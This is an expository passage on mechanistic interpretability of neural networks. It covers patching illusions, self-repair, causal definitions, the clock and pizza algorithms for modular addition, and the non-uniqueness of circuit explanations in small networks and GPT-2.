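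They also consider whether the MLP contains two real signals about the names' positions that normally cancel out, so that a patch along one direction would stop them from cancelling. But similar cancellation would have to occur in most of the layers between communicating components, and even in a layer with random weights, which is hard to believe. The case for an illusion in GPT-2 is therefore strong, but it depends heavily on heads and MLP layers being sensible units of explanation.

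The practical disagreement is smaller. Wu and colleagues also found the names' positions in the residual stream after layer 8, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70%, but hardly at all in the MLP, where the accuracy was 4%. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it. No signal can then bypass the patch at that position, whereas h₃ did in the toy network.

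### States that no input produces

Every activation that the toy network produces by itself has the form (x, 0, x), so the patched state (0, 1, −1) never occurs naturally. This alone is not enough reason to reject the patch. Patching h₃ from x = 1 into x = −1 gives (−1, 0, 1), which no input produces either, but the mismatch between h₁ and h₃ is harmless because the output ignores h₁. An unnatural state is a problem only if later steps respond to whatever is unnatural about it.

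*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes up this problem for patching in general. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score the answers of language models), summarises the result: some of the large effects found by patching are spurious, because they come from circuits that the model never uses on normal inputs. The library therefore includes a check. It first collects a component's activations on normal inputs and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

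D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between coordinates. By default, the library flags an activation if D is above 2. It labels a flagged patch "harmless" if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two scores, and "pernicious" otherwise.

The default threshold looks much too low for long vectors. If activations follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, their typical distance from the mean is about √d, or 8 for a vector of 64 numbers, so the library would flag nearly every natural activation too. The labels are also questionable. In the toy network, patching h₃ and patching (1, 1, 0) both lead to unnatural states and change the output completely, so a rule based on the size of the effect would label both pernicious. A flag is a good reason to trace how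 a patch produces its effect, but it doesn't prove that the effect is spurious.

### When removing a component changes little

The backup heads in the circuit for indirect object identification can lead to the opposite error. Because of them, disabling the regular name movers does much less damage than the name movers' normal contribution would suggest.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let all later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total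 effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

Later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, when the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLP layers also normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer no longer supported that answer. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

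Backups don't account for all of the 70%. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that opposed the output less, not from components that took over the lost function. Similarly, a car that loses some engine power may hardly slow down if the driver eases off the brake.

The researchers who discovered the backup heads suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the rest learns to manage without them. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so networks can learn to compensate without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes damage components by accident, which would reward the same kind of robustness.

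### How much of this is repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of prompts about facts. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was irregular. The model might compensate almost fully for losing a head at one token and hardly at all at the next, and sometimes it did better without the head. They reject simple rules such as "late heads are repaired by 70%".

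Some of the apparent repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. A head with a large direct effect often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. S then falls to a smaller number, S′, and everything that is left counts for more:

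change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The logit falls by less than half of the expected 0.5, although no head or MLP layer has changed what it does.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair they measured, though the amount depends on the kind of ablation. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and for all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

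Another part of what looks like repair may be something that layers do all the time. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on normal text, without any intervention. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would nearly always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero.

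They then changed how much of a layer's contribution the next layer received. When they doubled it, the next layer cancelled it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer often added something similar to what was missing, mainly in the earlier part of the network. So a layer that normally cancels part of the previous layer's output may look like a backup once that output is gone. Patrawala and colleagues warn that such extreme changes put the model in states it never reaches on its own, and that the compensation may have a separate cause. GPT-2 does not show the cancelling pattern, so cancelling cannot explain its backup heads.

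### Causes with a backup

Philosophers discussed backups long before anyone found them in transformers. Under a simple counterfactual test, one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. This test gives the wrong answer for a hospital with a generator that starts when the mains electricity fails. The mains normally power the lights, but the lights would have been on without them, so the test implies that the mains are not a cause. This is *preemption*, in which one cause produces the effect and keeps another from acting. In *overdetermination*, two causes both act and either would have been enough, as when two batteries in parallel power a lamp that needs only one.

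Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research inherited this weakness along with the counterfactual test. When several components are each sufficient for an answer, changing one at a time misses them systematically, so the error does not average out over more prompts. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the counterfactual theory in 1973, recognised that an effect need not depend on its cause, so he also counted something as a cause if a chain of dependences leads from it to the effect. This deals with some backups but not with overdetermination, where no step on the path from either cause makes a difference to the result.

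Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that can handle both. Halpern's revised version, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), has three conditions. X = x, where X may stand for one variable or several, is a cause of an outcome if

1. X = x and the outcome both happened;
2. for some set of other variables, which may be empty, changing X while holding that set at its *actual* values would have prevented the outcome;
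3. no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

Let A = 1 if a regular name mover head copies the right name, and B = 1 if a backup head does. The backup head copies the name only if the regular head doesn't, and the network gives the right answer (Y = 1) if either head copies it.

| Run | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A and hold B at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

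A fails the simple test because removing it leaves the answer unchanged. But the third run satisfies Halpern's second condition, so A = 1 is a cause of the answer. The backup is not a cause, because it did nothing in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues wondered whether to hold the original layer or the compensating ones responsible for an answer, and suggested that Halpern's framework might help. Applying it to this simple model supports holding the original layer responsible.

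Researchers can carry out the third run by saving the backup's normal output and writing it back in after removing A. Measuring a direct effect goes further by holding *every* other component at its normal value. This freezes too much when studying early layers, which affect the output almost entirely through later ones and so have hardly any direct effect. Freezing only the backups would be better, but researchers must first identify them. For one head of GPT-2 small, there are 143 other heads and so 2¹⁴³ possible sets to freeze.

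Now suppose that A and B always copy the name independently, so both are 1. With B held at its actual value, removing A changes nothing, so A = 1 is not a cause by itself. Removing both does change the answer, so the cause is the pair, of which each head is a part. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes on this definition. The original definition also allowed B to be held at values it did not actually have, within limits, so A was a cause by itself. Under either definition, we have to intervene on both heads to discover that A contributes, much as in the OR circuits described earlier.

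Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that equations alone cannot determine what people regard as a cause, and adds information about what normally happens. This creates a difficulty for networks, because the run that shows A to be a cause has both heads silent, a state the network may never reach on this task by itself. A researcher who rejects all unnatural states will not be misled by the silent unit in the toy network, but will also miss any cause that has a backup. The definition also takes its variables as given. If one variable of the toy network is the activation along (1, 1, 0), the definition counts it as a cause, because changing it changes the output.

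### Causes of intermediate steps

Mueller describes a second way to miss causes, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. So the last step in a chain may not depend on the first, even when each step depends on the one before it. Similarly, a component of a network may affect an intermediate result that the answer depends on, without affecting the answer itself. A search that keeps only components that affect the answer will miss it.

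Mueller found a likely example in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had identified a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but its circuit contained nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for what explains the feature's activation rather than the model's output. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in the first layer, then features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. It also showed that the layer-3 feature responds mainly to numbers and not to ordered lists in general.

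The features missing from the first circuit may still have affected the output, but too weakly for the search to keep them. Mueller expects dependence to fail often in networks, because a signal can usually travel from one component to another by a huge number of paths, but has not measured how often it does. Searching for the causes of every intermediate step also adds detail to the circuit. The second circuit included features that respond to numbers in citations, probably because many of the prompts contained citations, and a circuit with all such details would soon be too large to understand. Mueller advises searching with more varied text and testing the resulting circuit on text that differs from the search text in controlled ways.

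## Can different mechanisms produce the same behaviour?

GPT-2 small and a deeper network both answer "Paris", apparently by different mechanisms, and a network can often still answer correctly after losing the component that normally produces the answer. Philosophers call it *multiple realisability* when different underlying structures can produce the same function or state. They have mostly debated this about minds and brains, but their criteria also help decide whether two networks really work differently.

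### Octopuses and corkscrews

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Hilary Putnam argued against the theory that pain is a type of brain state. If it were, people, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in the same physical state whenever they were in pain. Putnam thought this very unlikely because their brains are so different. Jerry Fodor made a similar argument about other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). People have paid with strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically, so an economic law about payments does not correspond to any law of physics.

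Such arguments encouraged the view that psychologists can study the mind without studying the brain. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that this view does not follow from multiple realisability.

Other critics questioned the examples. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), point out that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain area in different species. People and octopuses seem to share one mental state with different realisations because philosophers describe the state in broad terms ("hunger") and the brains in detail. Human hunger and octopus hunger also differ when they are described in as much detail as the brains.

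In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), Lawrence Shapiro compares corkscrews. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design remove corks in the same way, because only the metal's rigidity matters. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two wings work differently. Shapiro then poses a dilemma. If two corkscrews share the properties that matter for the task, they are really one realisation. If they don't, there may be little to say about them as a group, except that they both remove corks.

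In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro add that the difference has to contribute to how the two things perform their shared function, and has to go beyond the ordinary variation found among things of one kind. For neural networks, this suggests a test. Two networks differ in a way that matters to an explanation if

1. they behave alike, at some stated level of detail;
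2. a step that contributes to the behaviour works differently in each, so that corresponding interventions would have different effects;
3. the difference is more than a relabelling of neurons, a rotation of coordinates or a detail that a good shared description leaves open.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is a good way to try the test because researchers can check every possible input. It works like adding hours on a clock, so 10 plus 3 is 1 modulo 12.

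Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it used rotations. With 12 numbers instead of 113, each step round the circle is an angle w of 30 degrees, and the algorithm works like this:

1. Place both numbers on the circle. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (cos, sin) = (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).
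2. Combine the coordinates to get those of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.87,
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = 0.50.
   This point is at 30 degrees, the position of 1.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer, 1, scores 1.

The neighbouring answers, 0 and 2, score 0.87, only slightly less than the right answer. Adding the scores from a second circle widens the gap. If the second circle has steps of 150 degrees, for example, these neighbours score −0.87 on it. The right answer then gets a total of 2, and no other answer gets more than 1.

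The trained network used five such circles, each with its own step size, or frequency. The sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained similar transformers to add modulo 59, and some seemed to use a different algorithm. These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but then averaged the two points instead of adding the angles.

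The average of the points for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15 degrees and only 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is 1 again. The average of the points for 6 and 7 lies at 195 degrees, which also doubles to 30 degrees (after a full turn). Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, which gives the pizza algorithm its name.

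The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the input. The pizza needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It can then double the angle using cos(2t) ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions of this in real networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that they listed the MLP layer's outputs for all inputs, which confirmed that the layer doubles the angle but did not explain how.

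The two algorithms choose the same answer, but with different confidence:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)),

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. In the example with 12 numbers and one circle, the scores for the right answer are:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
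| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 0 and 6 are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is at the centre, and the pizza algorithm cannot determine the right answer from it.

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. They compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which adds what it receives from both positions.

- *Sensitivity to each input.* In the pizza, a small change to either number's vector has the same effect on the logits, because only their average matters. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the network with constant attention scored 0.99 and the other 0.33.
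- *Dependence on a − b.* The right answer's logit depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the network with constant attention, but much less in the other.
- *Fit to the formulas.* When the researchers kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the clock formula about 75%.

Removing circles also affected the two networks differently. The network with ordinary attention still got every sum right with three circles. The one with constant attention got 32.8% right with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six. Each of the last three circles was paired with one of the first three, and placed numbers close together if they were nearly opposite each other on that first circle.

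These networks appear to satisfy the test, but only if "behaviour" means the top answer. They give the same answers, they combine the two numbers differently, and the same intervention affects them differently. Their logits differ even without an intervention, so for someone explaining the logits, this is not a case of one behaviour with two mechanisms. Bechtel and Mundale's warning about matching levels of detail therefore applies to networks too.

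### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and the pizza, though they seem different, are versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem implies that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10.

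A network adding modulo 59 can't split the problem up exactly, because 59 is prime. Instead, each circle gives its highest scores to a group of answers that are close together on that circle, and only the right answer is in every group. In the example with 12 numbers, the circle with 30-degree steps scores 0, 1 and 2 highest, and the circle with 150-degree steps scores 1, 6 and 8 highest, so only the right answer, 1, is in both groups.

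This description leaves open how a network combines two points on a circle, but it still makes predictions. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and they found roughly this growth in clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs. Shapiro's worry that different realisers share nothing beyond their function is therefore unfounded here.

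Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock occurs in practice. For a given frequency, the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed angles that differ from neuron to neuron. If φ = ψ for every neuron, the inputs to all these neurons together form the pizza's disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock's circle appears in neither case. The researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same disc in both. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in each. They also trained hundreds of new networks, and those with learned and with constant attention were nearly indistinguishable in this respect.

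This is strong evidence against a separate clock representation at that stage of the network. The networks still differ in sensitivity and in the effect of deleting circles, which could arise from how attention treats the two inputs or from what later steps do with the disc. Whether there are one or two algorithms depends partly on what someone wants to predict. The shared description is enough to predict how many circles a network needs, but not which sums will go wrong when someone deletes a circle.

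Networks that multiply are a clearer case of a difference that is only apparent. Earlier studies found that networks trained on modular multiplication use nearly all frequencies, unlike networks that add, which use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was an artefact of listing the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and analysing the networks in terms of exponents reveals only a few frequencies, as in networks that add.

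### Two readings of shuffled cards

Adding modulo 12 and shuffling cards are both examples of what mathematicians call a group, in which any two elements can be combined and each can be undone. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Two teams of researchers trained the same kind of small network to combine two such shuffles and described its mechanism differently.

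In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each shuffle a into a matrix ρ(a) and multiplies the matrices to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It scores each answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. When the matrices are rotations, this becomes the algorithm for modular addition. Two such sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and keeping only these parts of the logits lowered the network's error.

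Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of 1 × 1 matrices. On their account, neurons check simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 1. The card reaches place 1 only if j = k. One kind of neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for j = 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for k = 1 to 5, so its total input is zero exactly when j = k. The shuffles that pass one check form a *coset*, and enough such checks identify the whole shuffle.

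Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of one shuffle's contribution to the neurons, because matching values no longer cancelled, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss, as expected if all that matters is whether a neuron's input is zero. They argue that an account based on matrix multiplication does not predict this last result.

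Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had noticed real properties of the same neurons. Each neuron's weights come from a single set of matrices and are constant on cosets. Weights with both properties come from a small set of vectors that the matrices permute, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The paper also describes how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account explained, and why networks learn some sets of matrices more often than others of the same size. One common set needs only 25 neurons, while a rarer one needs 100.

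Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out to deviate from it. The coset account never gave a useful guarantee, although there might be a better way to turn it into a proof. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and got results in the same direction. Passing these interventions was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it.

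So the dispute mostly arose from incomplete descriptions of a single mechanism. But about half of the networks did not fit even the improved description, although they had the same design and the same task. Some of these networks may work differently in a way that matters.

### Where the variation lies

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of *universality*, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar things. In the strong form, the networks learn the same features and circuits, while in the weak form they only follow the same principles. Their own networks fitted the weak form. A network's random starting weights affected which sets of matrices it learned, how many, and in what order. In Zhong and colleagues' study of modular addition, only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more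 complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

A single network can also use different parts for different inputs. In the pizza network, one circle is useful for adding 6 and 7 but nearly useless for adding two numbers on opposite sides of it. The network has to rely on other circles for those sums. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks may also use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. An experiment that averages over all inputs would describe a mixture, which may not match how the network computes any particular sum.

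The mechanism can change during training while the behaviour on the training examples stays the same. Nanda and colleagues trained a network that soon got all its training examples right by memorising them, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to become accurate on new sums. They repeatedly measured its error during training, both with the key frequencies removed and with everything else removed. These measurements showed that the rotation mechanism had developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, so for a while the network contained two mechanisms for the same training examples. Accuracy on new sums improved suddenly only later, as training removed what the network had memorised.

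### Does flexibility defeat mechanistic explanation?

Some researchers concerned with AI safety draw a pessimistic conclusion from such flexibility. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Causal-mechanistic explanations are supposed to let people predict and control a behaviour by tracing it to particular components or activation patterns.
2. Networks can produce the same behaviour with many different components and patterns. They often compensate for damage, and it is possible to reshape their activation patterns considerably while preserving what they do.
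3. An explanation of one way of producing the behaviour therefore tells us little about the others.
4. Larger networks have room for more alternatives.
5. So causal-mechanistic explanation is of limited use for making AI systems safe, and will become less useful as they grow.

The second premise is well supported, although some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Some of the apparent self-repair is a side effect of normalisation, and the networks that were thought to multiply turned out to add instead.

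The third premise is the weakest, because an explanation does not have to be about particular components. A causal abstraction can describe what all the mechanisms that produce a behaviour have in common, as McCracken and colleagues' algorithm does for modular addition. A description such as "it adds modulo 59" is not enough, because it only restates the behaviour.

The premise is more convincing about tools than about explanations. A monitor that checks one direction for harmful behaviour may miss the same behaviour when the network produces it in another way, even if both ways follow the same abstract algorithm. Knowing the algorithm might help in building a better monitor, but the builder would still have to find out how it appears in the activations. Fodor's followers concluded from multiple realisability that they could ignore the underlying mechanisms, and the pessimists conclude that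 studying those mechanisms will not help much. The pizza network is a counterexample to both, because its way of adding explains which sums are hard for it.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

It is hard to test whether large networks share abstract algorithms if researchers must first work out each algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a test that avoids this step. Given two networks, A and B, it makes variants of A by changing only components that don't matter for the task, so the variants should still follow A's algorithm. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If A is consistently closer to its own variants than to B by this measure, A and B probably follow different algorithms. If B is closer about as often as the variants are, they probably follow the same one.

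The researchers do this in both directions. If q is the share of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant, then

congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|,

which is 1 if q is a half and 0 if the variant always wins.

They first tried this on transformers that they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting, and each algorithm had 100 variants. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

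On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights appeared to share an algorithm, so a larger network does not always use a new one, contrary to what the fourth premise might suggest.

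The method can also compare tasks within one network. In GPT-2, predicting the next token had an overall congruity of 0.48 with naming parts of speech. Congruity was significantly higher when the predicted token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, but not when it was an article or preposition. GPT-2 may therefore rely more on grammar to predict some tokens than others.

The method still requires interventions, because researchers first have to find out which components don't matter for the task. It may also miss a shared algorithm if two networks encode its variables in ways that no linear map can relate. Some results remain puzzling, such as the high congruity between the 160-million-weight Pythia model and GPT-2 medium. The theory behind the method defines sameness only relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so two networks can count as equivalent at one level and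 different at another.

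## Do the causal tests single out one explanation?

Two networks that behave alike may work differently, but one would expect a single network with fixed weights to have only one correct explanation at any given level of detail. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameter values. An explanation of a network would be identifiable if it were the only one to pass the tests.

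### Where first, or what first

Researchers look for mechanistic explanations in two main ways, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where". In the first, researchers find a circuit and then interpret its parts, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification. In the second, they propose an algorithm and then search the network for a place that matches each of its variables, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).

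The two strategies use different tests. A circuit passes if it gives the same answers as the whole network, and an interpretation of the circuit passes if each neuron's values fit the logical step the interpretation assigns it. A proposed algorithm passes if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, meaning that every interchange intervention has the same result in the network as in the algorithm.

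A small handmade network shows how much depends on the test. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1:

s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), t = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

p = ReLU(s − 1.4t), q = t,

output = p − 0.6q.

| Inputs | p | q | Output | p read as "or" | p read as XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

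Neuron q is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If we treat every value of p above 0.5 as a 1, p computes "at least one input is 1", and the last step gets XOR by combining p with q. If we put the cut-off at 0.8 instead, p already computes XOR and the last step copies it. Both interpretations fit every value in the table.

We can use an interchange intervention to decide between them. If we run the network on (0, 1) but copy p from the run on (1, 1), p is 0.6 and q is still 0, so the output is 0.6, which we can count as a 1. The swap leaves the answer unchanged, which fits the "or" reading because p stands for 1 before and after the swap. On the XOR reading, the answer should have changed to 0.

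Interventions don't show where the network computes "or", though. Neurons s and t carry the same two facts one layer earlier, and the same algorithm also matches the network's output under every possible swap there.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation. One of them learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible subgraph of this network with all other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 of these circuits always gave the right answer. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates, ignoring readings that only swapped 0 and 1. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

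For the other strategy, the researchers counted 56 ways to build XOR from "and", "or" and "not" that might fit into a network of this depth. They tried only two of them on this network. Both reached an IIA of 100%, through a total of 159 different mappings, not counting those that were only narrower versions of others.

Some of these explanations do not seriously conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, because the two places imply different causal paths. By that standard, the handmade network has at least two explanations, one in each layer, but they hardly conflict, since the network computes "or" in one layer and passes the result to the next. The figure of 45,543 also comes from the weaker test, which accepts readings that an intervention could exclude. The 159 mappings are more worrying, because they passed the causal test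 and belong to two different algorithms.

The problem got worse as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the researchers found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers of circuit interpretations are higher, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

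By contrast, the number of explanations fell when a network with three neurons per layer learned more logic gates in parallel, up to four, probably because fewer neurons were available for each gate. Beyond four, the number did not change significantly. Large language models learn a huge number of tasks, so there is reason to hope that they have fewer rival explanations per task than a network that only computes XOR.

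Such small networks may be nothing like the models people want to understand, so Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It received 784 pixels and had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons each. They could not enumerate the circuits of the whole network, but they enumerated those of the small final part and found 3,209 valid ones. Any valid circuit in the first part can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This shows that realistic inputs don't remove the problem, but the part they examined was still tiny.

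### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) have since reported evidence from a real language model, GPT-2, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for circuits that can identify indirect objects when everything else in the network is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for every connection the first circuit used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence. The circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those used by either, about as many as expected by chance.

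Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times and got circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Just 11 connections appeared in all of them. These might look like the core of the mechanism, and on their own they still had an accuracy above 90%. The researchers then cut them down to three connections, which reached 86.7%:

input → first MLP layer → one attention head in layer 10 → output.

The three-connection circuit probably favors the right name by crude counting. Its head is one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found, which *lower* the logit of names they attend to. In this circuit, the head's queries and keys receive no information about the text, so it should give every position the same weight. The repeated name then counts twice and the other name once, so the head lowers the repeated name's logit more. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the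 task without the steps that Wang and colleagues found for directing attention to the right name.

This weakens Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the alternative circuits are all active when the network runs normally, rather than being backups. Their main experiments show that each circuit is sufficient when the rest of the network is switched off, but that could also be true of a circuit that normally contributes little or does something different. The three connections do matter in the full network, at least together, since removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, while removing any one left it at 99.8% or higher.

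Some of the variety also arises because the test is easy to pass. A circuit only has to rank the right name above one wrong name, and many parts of a network can do that. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to choose the right name with circuits trained to match the network's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% in the first group and 34% in the second. The stricter test therefore removed much of the disagreement, but far from all of it.

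Arbitrary choices by researchers can also change the circuit. The search program ACDC visits the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues changed the order, the resulting circuits averaged about 353 connections, but only 174 connections appeared in all of them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially, and proposes a search with guarantees of stability. The circuit also depends on the size of its parts. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of heads and MLP layers are similar across examples but also across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

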